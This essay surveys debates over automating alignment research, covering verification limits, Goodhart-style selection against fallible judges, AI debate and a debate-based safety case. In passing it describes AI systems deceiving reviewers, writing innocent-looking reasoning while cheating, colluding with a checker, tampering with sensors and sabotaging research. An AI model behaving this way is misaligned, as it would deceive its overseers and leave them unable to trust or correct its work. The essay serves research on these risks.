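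*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on a later project in which agents also had to find their own questions. They produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had compared the AI reviewers' judgments with human decisions.

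### What a proof leaves open

Proof is another way to check research without relying on an expert's opinion. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If an AI proved thousands of theorems about alignment this way, nobody would need to read the proofs to know they were valid. Carlsmith doesn't count such work as conceptual. But he points out that formal methods can't check whether the formal statement captures the real concern, so someone still has to decide that.

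*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A programmer wants a program that sorts lists, and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and a computer can prove that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Amster and colleagues collected 182 cases in which the specification of a short program didn't match its description, and all 182 programs passed formal verification.

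AI can catch many of these mismatches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared descriptions with formal statements in four languages, and its average accuracy on matching and mismatched pairs was 80–84%. Accuracy rose to 88–93% when another model first translated the formal statement into plain English without seeing the description. A model that already knows what a statement is supposed to mean is more likely to read that meaning into it. But these tests used textbook programs and competition maths problems, whose requirements are fairly clear. It is much less clear what a formal statement of "this AI is not scheming" should contain.

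The intended meaning of a problem can be uncertain even in pure mathematics. In January 2026, an AI system called Aristotle proved a result about a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the published wording was vague, and at first it wasn't clear whether Aristotle had solved the version Erdős intended. Mathematicians only had to choose between readings of a single question. Aristotle produced another formal proof two days after the first, and the problem is now considered solved.

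Alignment research already has some machine-checked theorems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) contains one about debate, with a version in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that the debaters and judge can query. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from this assumption, but not that people behave like the oracle. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Li, Xun and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better than theirs on the class of problems they study. They conclude that further progress needs a different assumption about human judgment. Finding a realistic one is partly conceptual work.

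Some questions in alignment theory aren't ready for proof. A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an online discussion about mathematicians and AI risk, says that many of these questions are either ill-defined or too hard. One is how an agent should reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. No such situation exists to examine, so someone has to work out philosophically what properties a good answer should have before a mathematician can look for one.

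Limits on computation also restrict what researchers can check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that it is NP-hard to check whether a standard feed-forward neural network has a given alignment property for every possible input. This means that no known method is fast in all cases. For systems as general as an ordinary computer program, no method can do this check in every case, much as Rice's theorem implies for code. These results rule out a universal test, but researchers may still be able to prove useful properties of a particular, restricted system.

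### How much conceptual research does the plan need?

According to Carlsmith, some people think conceptual research is basically the only alignment research that matters, and others think it is basically irrelevant. He assumes that building safe superintelligence will take a lot more conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If it did, and people needed a lot of AI help to make those advances, the plan would be circular, because they couldn't get that help from the AI they were still trying to build.

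He thinks building an alignment MVP mostly requires much more of the empirical research people already do, some of which could improve the methods for judging conceptual work. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which doesn't necessarily require its builders to do much physics themselves.

However, someone would still have to combine the test results into a judgment about whether the alignment MVP is safe. Carlsmith accepts that this judgment is partly conceptual. He notes that safety cases for nuclear power and aircraft also require such judgments, and that people may be able to make them without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about this step, because safety assessments involve many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

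The Anthropic studies give some idea of how much conceptual work goes into choosing good measurements. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations. For the August study, people inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. That modest amount of work supports Carlsmith's optimism, but researchers had already studied these failures and built benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues warn that other failures may have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models, and that these failures could become dangerous in more capable models. Someone would have to recognise that such a failure was worth looking for before anyone could measure it.

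## Why do critics say judging alignment ideas is as hard as producing them?

People who don't know which failures to look for can't easily tell whether an AI has looked for the right ones. Much of the criticism of automated alignment research starts from this problem. Three of the best-known critics are John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote a widely used cryptography library, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent AI debate, has replied to all three.

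The critics' objections apply differently to Leike's strong and weak claims. The strong claim is that people can at least avoid ever accepting a bad proposal. The weak claim is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

### Problems chosen because they are easy to check

Wentworth thinks the comparison with P and NP proves much less than people assume, because it covers only problems whose solutions are quick to check. It doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are like that.

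His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone who can program can do this, for instance by printing one word and stopping. Verification is harder here than generation because it requires establishing that a given program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

A commenter replied that this argument compares an easy case of generation with the hardest cases of verification. Suppose a customer orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The builder can simply make it twelve inches tall. If he delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments and a definition of "tall" to judge it, but she can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts may receive one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic. She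 has to be right about the programs she accepts, but she can reject the rest without knowing whether they halt.

Another commenter argued that if the person generating an answer and the person checking it face the same question, checking never has to be harder, because the checker can ignore the answer and solve the problem herself. This doesn't apply to Wentworth's example because the questions differ. The programmer can choose any program she understands, while the checker has to assess whatever program she is given.

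Wentworth answered that rejecting unclear work doesn't stop an adversary, because a supplier who wants to fool the customer will look for a program that seems obviously fine to her. The commenter accepted that attackers have this advantage, since they can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere, but he argued that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden bad behaviour, and thought laypeople could quickly follow the tricks when someone explained them.

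Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people wouldn't notice flaws they can't recognise. He pointed to juries, which often fail to see that one lawyer has found a real flaw in the other's case. The commenter replied that people can look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software an attacker can settle a dispute about a flaw by breaking into the system. Nobody can safely settle a dispute about a future superintelligence that way.

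The halting example shows that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. The weak claim about alignment research could still be true, but the strong claim could be true only if people can tell when a proposal is beyond them.

Wentworth also argued, in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, that evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust, precise versions of their main concepts. He said evaluation gets hard even in physics when nobody has a good mathematical description of the phenomenon, and that alignment has no such descriptions yet. Christiano replied that people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can invent one. He put alignment between mathematics and fields where everything depends on complicated judgments, and said some parts of it seemed much easier to evaluate than others.

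### Clients who don't know what to look for

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy each thinks verification is. He uses the things in his house as evidence. If he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in some way he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For example, he has often had a sore neck at his desk, and took a while to work out that the chair and screen put his head at an awkward angle. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects AI-generated alignment research to have similar unnoticed flaws, with worse consequences.

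An earlier essay by Wentworth compares people who outsource alignment research to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven mutually perpendicular lines on a flat page. A client like this can't tell a real expert from a confident charlatan, and she can't improve by trial and error because she doesn't notice when the work has failed. If developers can't distinguish expert writing on alignment from inexpert writing, they can't reward an AI for the expert kind. Wentworth advises people who hope to delegate alignment to learn more about it first, and he thinks even partial understanding would help.

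Commenters had several answers. One was that it is easier to tell that a bottle is watertight than to make one. A commenter who largely shares Christiano's view said that hidden defects in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if the buyer could more easily build a better one than notice the defects. This is a good defence of the weak claim that judging is easier than producing, but it doesn't show that the buyer would notice a defect that could kill her.

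Others pointed out that executives routinely delegate work they couldn't do themselves. Tim Cook, for example, could not have designed every part of an iPhone. Wentworth replied that this works mostly because the work is partly standardised and experts can catch one another's mistakes. For example, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have some idea of which treatments could work.

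Another commenter argued that a client needs no expertise if success is visible. John F. Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon without knowing how to build a rocket. But Louis XV could not have bought a smallpox vaccine this way, because his doctors had no standard way to test whether one worked. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that alignment also currently lacks a reliable test.

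Some of Wentworth's critics accused him of inferring that "most important properties are hard to verify" from "some properties are hard to verify". He replied that his argument needed only one hard-to-verify property. If people's survival depends on a system having a property they can't verify, they can't safely outsource its alignment. His candidates are whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new situations the way people's notions do.

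One commenter replied that strategic deception covers many behaviours, some of which people can test for. He said developers could study the simple kinds to learn about the complicated ones, and stop using a training process that often produced deceptive AIs. But he conceded that if a developer is committed to building a powerful AI, what matters is whether that AI has a fatal flaw that nobody can find. He thought the chance of success in that case was pretty low. Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that people will successfully outsource most alignment work, though he doesn't expect it to usually work.

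The single-property argument challenges the strong claim. It challenges the weak claim only if an AI assistant can't point out the missing property either. Wentworth raised this possibility with Carlsmith. If he asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key concept, he can usually check any concept it names, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is scheming, the problem resembles getting an AI to suggest a more efficient model design, where people also see only the suggestions it makes. Both cases seem to be problems of getting good suggestions out of a model, but the consequences of an omission differ, since a developer who misses a better design only loses some efficiency.

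Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, describes how the same blind spot could affect the decision to deploy. Company leaders and governments will probably hold back an AI while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but they may deploy it if the remaining problems are obscure or hard to understand. He argues that work on the visible problems can therefore have little or even negative value, because solving them brings deployment closer. If he is right, an automated research programme whose judges kept choosing problems they already understood could make the situation worse, even if all its work was sound.

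### Selecting for what persuades the judge

A judge who makes occasional mistakes becomes less reliable when someone optimises for her approval, because a search for proposals that look promising to her will also turn up proposals that fool her. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people meant it to measure once they optimise hard for it. Wentworth called this the main problem with the plan in Leike's post.

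When good proposals are rare, even a fairly accurate judge accepts mostly bad ones, and optimisation makes this worse. Suppose 10% of 1,000 proposals are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. She then accepts 90 good proposals and 180 bad ones, so only a third of those she accepts are good.

A second judge with the same error rates would help a lot if her mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Together they would accept 81 good proposals and 36 bad ones, so 69% of the accepted proposals would be good. If the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, she adds nothing. Training on the first judge's approval could also make bad proposals more convincing. If the first judge then accepts 80% of the bad proposals, she accepts 720 of them along with 90 good ones. Only 11% of the accepted proposals are good, which is hardly better than choosing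 at random.

A commenter on Leike's post described a much more extreme case. Consider every possible text of 10,000 bits, which is about 1,250 characters. Suppose that 2^200 of these texts are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of those are correct. A proposal chosen at random from the promising ones then has a chance of being correct of

2^100 / 2^200 = 1 / 2^100

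or about 1 in 10^30. Choosing more strictly for how promising a proposal looks won't fix this. The AI also needs 100 bits of selection towards the truth, where each bit halves the number of wrong candidates for every correct one. The commenter thought developers might plausibly find those bits somewhere else.

When the judge in the earlier example accepts a proposal, the odds that it is good increase by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which is about 2.2 bits of evidence. Reaching 100 bits would take about 46 such judgments, all with independent errors.

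Giving the judge more time would help. Someone asked whether the 2^200 proposals would still look right after a top researcher such as Christiano had studied one for a week. The answer was a guess that perhaps 2^300 proposals would persuade a judge making a quick judgment in training, while 2^250 would persuade Christiano after a day of thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 of them are correct, even five years of study leaves a shortfall of 50 bits. All these numbers are invented, so the calculation illustrates the worry but doesn't show how large it is.

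Wentworth generalized the argument by considering all possible ten-page documents. A document has to meet one complicated condition to look good and a second to also be good. Because there are so many possible documents, each added condition typically cuts the number that qualify by an exponential factor.

Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to human research. Most of the persuasive documents a person could write are also wrong, yet people sometimes do good work. He also noted that the conclusion is the same however clever the judge is, and took this as a sign that counting persuasive documents misses what matters. He preferred to imagine delegating to people who don't care about the truth, and to ask whether they would find it easier to trick the judge or to do the work. If the judge has only a short time, tricking her is obviously easier. With long evaluations and well-informed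 critics, he thinks good work rapidly becomes easier, though this depends on the kind of work.

Wentworth answered that human researchers have not only the finished proposal but also some insight into how they reached it, so they can trust the process as well as the result. A researcher who explains her thinking well can pass some of that confidence on to readers, because it is harder for a person to fake a whole line of thought than a conclusion. An AI may think so differently that making up a plausible human line of thought is easier for it than following one. The experiment by Baker and colleagues gives this some support, since their model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while it kept cheating.

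Christiano's reply shows that counting documents can't settle the question, because neither people nor AIs pick them at random. The answer depends on how an AI arrives at its proposals. One commenter suggested training an AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for reviewers' approval. It would then be no more likely than human authors to produce work that fools people, at least if its own goals caused no trouble. Anthropic's agents searched for high scores and found new tricks after each patch, which is closer to what Wentworth feared.

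The counting argument seriously weakens the strong claim if the judge is unaided. In the same discussion, Leike agreed that people will eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-generated proposals from ones that only look good, and said he was relying on AI assistance. The argument applies to the weak claim only if that assistance gives the judge no more information about which proposals are correct.

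### Being too easily convinced

Leike had warned that if people couldn't evaluate alignment proposals, even a correct one would struggle to win support. Dai expected the opposite problem, because he thinks informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. He gave the histories of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. He said formal proofs don't help much, because of the gap between a formal statement and the real concern. If people learned to distrust arguments and kept looking for flaws, they would have to decide when it was safe to stop and "hit the run button".

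Christiano replied that recognising a good encryption system is easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than inventing it. He thought the same was true of good formalisms and of good arguments that a formalism is inadequate. People do make mistakes, but he thought many of Dai's examples from cryptography involved fairly obvious gaps that would have prompted a search for something better if cheap AI labour had been available.

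Dai then argued that this comparison leaves out the effort of learning how to judge. AES is a standard encryption method that experts widely consider secure. Before anyone could judge such a method, cryptographers had to discover the kinds of attack it must resist. Dai guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps 10% as much effort as acquiring the knowledge. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. He suggested that if someone learned how to recognise a truly secure system, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that led up to it.

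This criticism is the most direct challenge to the weak claim. Dai guesses that learning to judge takes 10 units of work and producing a design takes 1. If so, an AI that only produces designs reduces the human effort from 11 units to 10, far less than the 83-fold gain implied by Leike's conference figures. But cryptographers can reuse what they learned about attacks to judge the next design, so the effort per design falls over time. How much this helps in alignment depends on how often more capable models fail in new ways. AIs could also do some of the learning by proposing attacks for people to confirm.

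Dai thinks philosophy is the better comparison, because cryptography is easier than alignment. Philosophers rarely have anything as decisive as the attacks cryptographers can demonstrate. He still holds this view. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his list from November 2025, includes the need for AIs to be competent at philosophy before they can help with safety research.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that developers can ultimately judge progress in AI capabilities by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, but have only fallible human judgment for alignment. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible. If it's true, automated alignment research could be much faster than human research and still fall behind capabilities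 research.

### Plans that people can't foresee the effects of

Yudkowsky's objection is about AIs that are much more capable than their judges. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers an AI that people want to use for a "pivotal act", meaning one large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that nobody could check the AI's plan for such an act before carrying it out:

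- The AI considers options that people would never think of.
- Its plan takes effect through a world that people only partly understand.
- The plan is useful because it relies on facts that the AI knows and people don't.
- An AI that understands its own situation can choose outputs that deceive the people checking them.

He argues that people could foresee everything an AI's plan would do only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field. He compares the problem to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they wouldn't know the physics.

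He expects the training signal to fail too, because an AI that learns from human ratings will also learn the raters' systematic mistakes. He also doesn't think people can rely on one powerful AI to check another, because an AI that designs a dangerous machine could promise the checker a share of the gains for approving the design.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the claim that people can't verify such contributions "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. He also rejects the idea that one huge act is necessary, because aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, partly by advancing alignment research. He expected AIs to be useful for that research well before they became catastrophically dangerous. The Anthropic experiments of 2026 fit this last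 prediction, but they can't show whether people could check the work of an AI far more capable than themselves.

On collusion, Christiano says the checks don't depend on AIs wanting to oppose each other. Developers can train an AI to find compelling objections to another AI's proposals and keep the versions that do it well. He also doubts that AIs will become superhuman at persuading people before they are superhuman at research, since developers will train them mainly for research and give them tools designed for it. These replies matter for the weak claim because it assumes people can get honest help from AIs.

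Christiano does concede that humanity usually settles hard technical disagreements by seeing what works, and that it will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions about alignment. His list of difficulties includes an AI tampering with sensors in ways that people couldn't recognise even after a very long examination, and harmful actions that have no visible consequences for years. His appeal to experience in research and development is least convincing for these cases, because that experience comes largely from fields where failures show up.

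Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that people must carry out before they can see the results. A research paper differs because a reader can sometimes check its reasoning, or repeat an experiment on a small model, without predicting everything that will follow from using the method. Leike's alignment MVP also doesn't have to be smarter than the best human researchers. But anyone who uses the research to approve a much more capable AI faces Yudkowsky's problem again.

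In a later edition of the MIRI essay, he says he doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. They could trust the textbook's source, whereas they would have to distinguish an AI's good proposals from convincing fakes.

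### Bad research from AIs that aren't scheming

Since 2025, critics have focused more on a failure that doesn't require a deceptive AI. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), Wentworth imagines a lab that asks an early, useful AI to work out how to align superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but isn't good. The lab can't test the work on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. In a passage quoted in *Anti-slop interventions* (2025), the lab adopts the non-solution, speeds up the AI's self-improvement and discovers the mistake too late.

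Wentworth expects the same AI to be making real breakthroughs in physics or biology at that point, because people can check work in those fields more easily. Impressive results there would then be poor evidence that its alignment research was sound. The two papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues match only part of his account, since they were weak but didn't fool the expert reviewers.

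*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) summarises the worry that Wentworth and Yudkowsky share as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help because they don't know how to make powerful AI safe, so if they train it on their own judgments about research they can't do, it may repeat their bad ideas. The essay replies to the two critics but grants that grading research might be only slightly easier than writing it.

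Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether slop is a separate problem. One suggested that an AI that keeps producing slop is effectively a mediocre AI, and that more capable AIs, if aligned, would help everyone make fewer mistakes. That would be reassuring if the improvement came before developers relied on the research for a dangerous decision.

In a more recent comment, Dai distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard to solve alignment from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. Users can often see the first problem in ordinary tasks. He suspects the second may be more serious because it is harder to notice. Developers could fix the visible misbehaviour and be left with AIs whose solutions "look good to humans and themselves". An AI reviewer with the same blind spots would approve those solutions too. This would undermine the weak claim as well as the strong one, even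 though every AI was trying to help.

In a 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that automated research could lead people to believe that a severely misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. The final safety assessment, they say, should show that the risk is low, and it should also be calibrated, which means that among systems given a 1% chance of scheming, about 1 in 100 are schemers. Anyone can see whether an assessment reports a low risk, but to check whether it is calibrated, people would need to know the truth about many such systems, and they have to decide about the next one before they have that record.

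## How would a debate over an AI's research proposal work?

Christiano's answer to the critics was that developers can train one AI to find compelling objections to another's proposals. Debate turns this into a game with rules. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version:

1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
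3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each debater learns to win as often as it can.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, which keeps them evenly matched. The judge can simply be told to choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". Debate as a method depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

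A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare it to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move is good, but can let two strong players continue from it and then count the score. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and each debater steers towards the branch where it expects the other to lose. A debater who switches to a new answer midway has conceded. Refuting one of the opponent's points is enough to win, even if the others stand. Judges may find this hard to accept when the remaining points were more convincing.

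### A debate about a lie detector

Suppose the proposer, the AI that built the lie detector in the earlier example, recommends using the detector to check the company's next model for deception. A second AI, the critic, argues that the detector will fail on more capable models. They debate whether it will catch at least 90% of the next model's deceptive statements, with the proposer arguing that it will and the critic that it won't.

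The judge is a researcher who has only one afternoon, which is not enough time to work through the proposer's code and 60-page report. So the proposer splits its answer into sub-claims, and the critic picks one to challenge. If that sub-claim is still too complicated to judge, the proposer splits it again. Either debater can show the judge short extracts from the code or the logs, as long as the system guarantees that the extracts are genuine. The table lists five sub-claims and where a challenge to each could end.

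| Proposer's sub-claim | Critic's challenge | What the judge has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The detector caught 950 of 1,000 lies in a test | The log shows only 880 | Which number is in the log |
| The test and training statements don't overlap | Test statement 412 is also in the training data | Whether two lines of text are the same |
| The detector responds to lying, whatever the topic | Nearly all the lies were about geography | Whether it passes a new test on other topics |
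| It worked equally well on three models of increasing size, so it will work on the next | The next model may represent lies differently | How far to trust a trend beyond the data |
| Lies told on request resemble the lies of a deceptive model | A model that lies to protect a goal may do it differently | How alike two kinds of lying are |

The judge can settle the disputes about the log and the overlap in a few minutes. The dispute about topics takes longer, but the debaters can agree beforehand on a test to settle it. Neither method works for the dispute about the next model. Both debaters accept the results for the three existing models and disagree about one that nobody has built, so the judge has nothing to check.

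The proposer could try to settle the dispute about kinds of lying with an experiment. Suppose it trains a small model to pursue a hidden goal and lie about it, and the detector catches 91% of those lies. The judge can check that figure. The critic then replies that a model given a hidden goal on purpose may not resemble one that developed such a goal by accident. The debate has reduced a 60-page report to the question of how much the judge can infer about the next model from this experiment, but the judge has only its own judgment to answer it with. Bowkis and colleagues give almost the same question as an example of a sub-task that stays fuzzy. They think splitting up a problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research.

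Debates about good research may end with the judge relying on her judgment alone more often than debates about bad research do, because the critic attacks wherever it has the best chance of winning. If the proposer misreported its test, the critic can win by pointing to the log. If the proposer did all the measurable parts well, the critic's best chance is a point on which the judge is unsure, and her existing beliefs then matter a lot. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may accept a false answer because they already believe it, and suggest using several judges or giving more weight to the ones who prove less biased.

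They would also let a debater answer that nobody can know yet, and win if it can defend that answer. For the lie detector, this may be the most accurate answer, and it would give the company reason not to rely on the detector. However, if "nobody can know" always wins, debate is useless. They propose that when evidence is only suggestive, debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that the critic can attack a weak point only if the proposer has overstated its confidence in it. The judge might then have to decide whether 70% or 50% confidence is more reasonable, and people often find such arguments difficult.

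Li and colleagues give the critic another option, which is to check randomly chosen pieces of the evidence for a claim. In their example, an AI agent writes a quantitative social science paper claiming that a statistical assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the agent says that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If it is false that most of the papers do, then at most 49 do, so the agent must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error, and ten picks would find at least one about 95% of the time.

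But if the agent says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single error reverses the majority, and the critic would have to check them all. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the critic can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the agent loses. The case for the lie detector also fails if any one of its five sub-claims is false. A critic can check all five, but if a safety argument depended on hundreds of sub-claims in this way, checking a few of them wouldn't be enough.

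### Training a researcher or settling one question

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a training method. The research agent argues against a copy of itself on a huge number of questions, and the verdicts gradually change how it behaves. A reward model can give most of the verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates. The debates can stop after training. Someone who then asks about the lie detector just gets an answer and relies on the honesty the agent has learned. An occasional wrong verdict does little harm because random errors tend to cancel out, although consistent ones don't.

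A company could also hold a single debate to decide a strategic question, such as whether to spend next year's research budget on lie detectors or on methods that don't depend on reading a model's internal activity. It could spend weeks on the debate, appoint several judges and pause to run any experiment the debaters disagree about. But if the judges get it wrong, the company acts on the mistake, and there are no other verdicts to cancel it out.

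A one-off debate also needs debaters that have already learned to debate well. The hope that honesty wins applies to agents that have trained until neither can find a better strategy, and two ordinary chatbots told to disagree may be far from that point. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

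### The AI Security Institute's safety case

The most developed proposal combines debate training with restrictions on where the agent works. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before using such an agent for AI research inside the company. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they say the argument is not strong with current techniques. It mainly addresses deliberate sabotage, but most of it also applies to honest mistakes.

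Their agent is slightly better than people, and the company runs two copies of it. One copy advises researchers on ideas, priorities and experimental designs, but can't run code. The other works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The questions are all about AI research and exclude value judgments. The developer has to defend four claims:

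1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent stays mostly honest during use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

"Honest" here means giving correct answers, so a sincere agent with a mistaken theory of lie detection would not count as honest.

Being good at the game means that neither debater could do much better by playing differently. Developers can see when the agent's results level off, but this may happen because it never tried a better strategy. For example, if a critic never mentions the difference between lies told on request and other lies, training can't reward it for that winning argument. Buhl and colleagues therefore need "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent hasn't missed strategies that would earn a high reward. They don't know how to get these guarantees, and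 call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was already playing close to its best.

UK AISI also published the sketch on a forum, where a commenter argued that fully solving the exploration problem would be almost as hard as aligning the AI. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, which would make it hard to know when they were good enough.

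Buhl and colleagues connect good play with honesty by imagining a complete debate, which follows every possible argument and has a verdict at the end of each one. Nobody could run such a debate in practice, so the developer has to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers. It may not if a debater can hide a flaw among too many plausible steps.

The complete debate also has to be right most of the time. It might not be if good research taste can't be broken down into arguments, or if a term changes meaning during the debate. In the lie-detector debate, "deceptive" could mean "saying something false when asked to" in one sub-claim and "hiding a goal" in another. A judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice. Buhl and colleagues say that some versions of debate prevent this, but that the one they chose doesn't.

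They also assume that human judges make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them, and that the model standing in for the judges copies their judgments accurately. They suggest testing judges in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but say that good judgment there may not carry over. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

In the forum discussion, Dai worried that debates would raise kinds of questions that judges had never considered, and that people deal with such questions through philosophy, which is slow. Irving replied that a debate could at least show where existing ideas stop being reliable. The limits of Newton's physics, for instance, began to appear long before anyone had a replacement. Similarly, a judge who can't follow a new theory of machine deception might still see that the old theory doesn't cover the next model, and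 refuse to rely on it. Irving accepted that this won't help if people can only succeed by using the new theory.

To keep the agent honest during use, the company puts every answer and action through a debate and regularly retrains the agent with the same reward as before. Finished papers get a stricter check. For each one, the company trains a version of the agent specifically to assess it, for instance by debating whether the paper contains untrue claims, and uses the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. As with adding a second judge, repeating the debate helps only if the errors are at least partly independent.

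### How many errors can research tolerate?

Some errors will remain, so the setting has to be low-stakes. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* (2021) defines a setting as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care about the average over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Buhl and colleagues express this as a requirement that ρk be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining.

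They would also estimate how many bad actions it takes to cause unacceptable harm. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run and gets 1% of them wrong, which is two on average. If serious harm takes 20 bad actions, it will almost never happen. If one is enough, and the errors are independent, the chance of harm in a single run is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Many research questions are low-stakes in this sense. If the agent recommends a poor way to train the lie detector, someone loses a few days, and the next test will probably reveal the problem. Most research teams would be happy with an assistant that was wrong 1% of the time.

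Choosing an agenda is a much worse fit. If a company puts most of its research agents on lie detectors for a year, one mistaken verdict can waste a year's work, however rare such verdicts are. The company can limit the damage by reviewing its choice every month, if early results show whether the agenda is working. Deploying a dangerous model may leave no chance for a review, so it belongs with the cases where one bad action is enough to cause serious harm.

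Small answers can also add up to large decisions. Resetting the data centre erases the agent's work in progress, but people keep the papers and use them to choose agendas and assess the next model. An error in the lie detector's test results does little harm while the detector is an experiment, but could do a lot once the company relies on it. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) described how an agent's answers could each be reasonable and yet consistently lead researchers away from a promising direction. Debates about individual answers could miss this, because none of the answers is wrong.

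The low-stakes claim seems least true of the copy of the agent that advises on priorities, but the detailed argument covers only the copy in the data centre. Buhl and colleagues say the adviser needs a separate argument, which would have to address misleading advice and people relying on it too much. In the forum discussion, one of them agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part of the sketch, partly because the company might not keep the restrictions in place.

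### Ideas for decisions that allow no mistakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous systems probably won't be low-stakes. They think the sketch could still be useful for early systems, which might do essential alignment research under careful restrictions before anyone builds the dangerous ones. They also have some ideas for high-stakes settings.

One idea is to hold debates about candidate actions before choosing one. An agent could propose 20 agendas, debates could remove most of the bad ones, and the company would choose from the rest. This is expected to solve only part of the problem. *UK AISI's Alignment Team* suggests averaging over many outputs, so that no single answer is decisive. Both methods help against occasional errors, but not if the agent and the judges share a false belief about which lies a detector can catch, because that belief will lead them to favour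 the same bad agenda every time.

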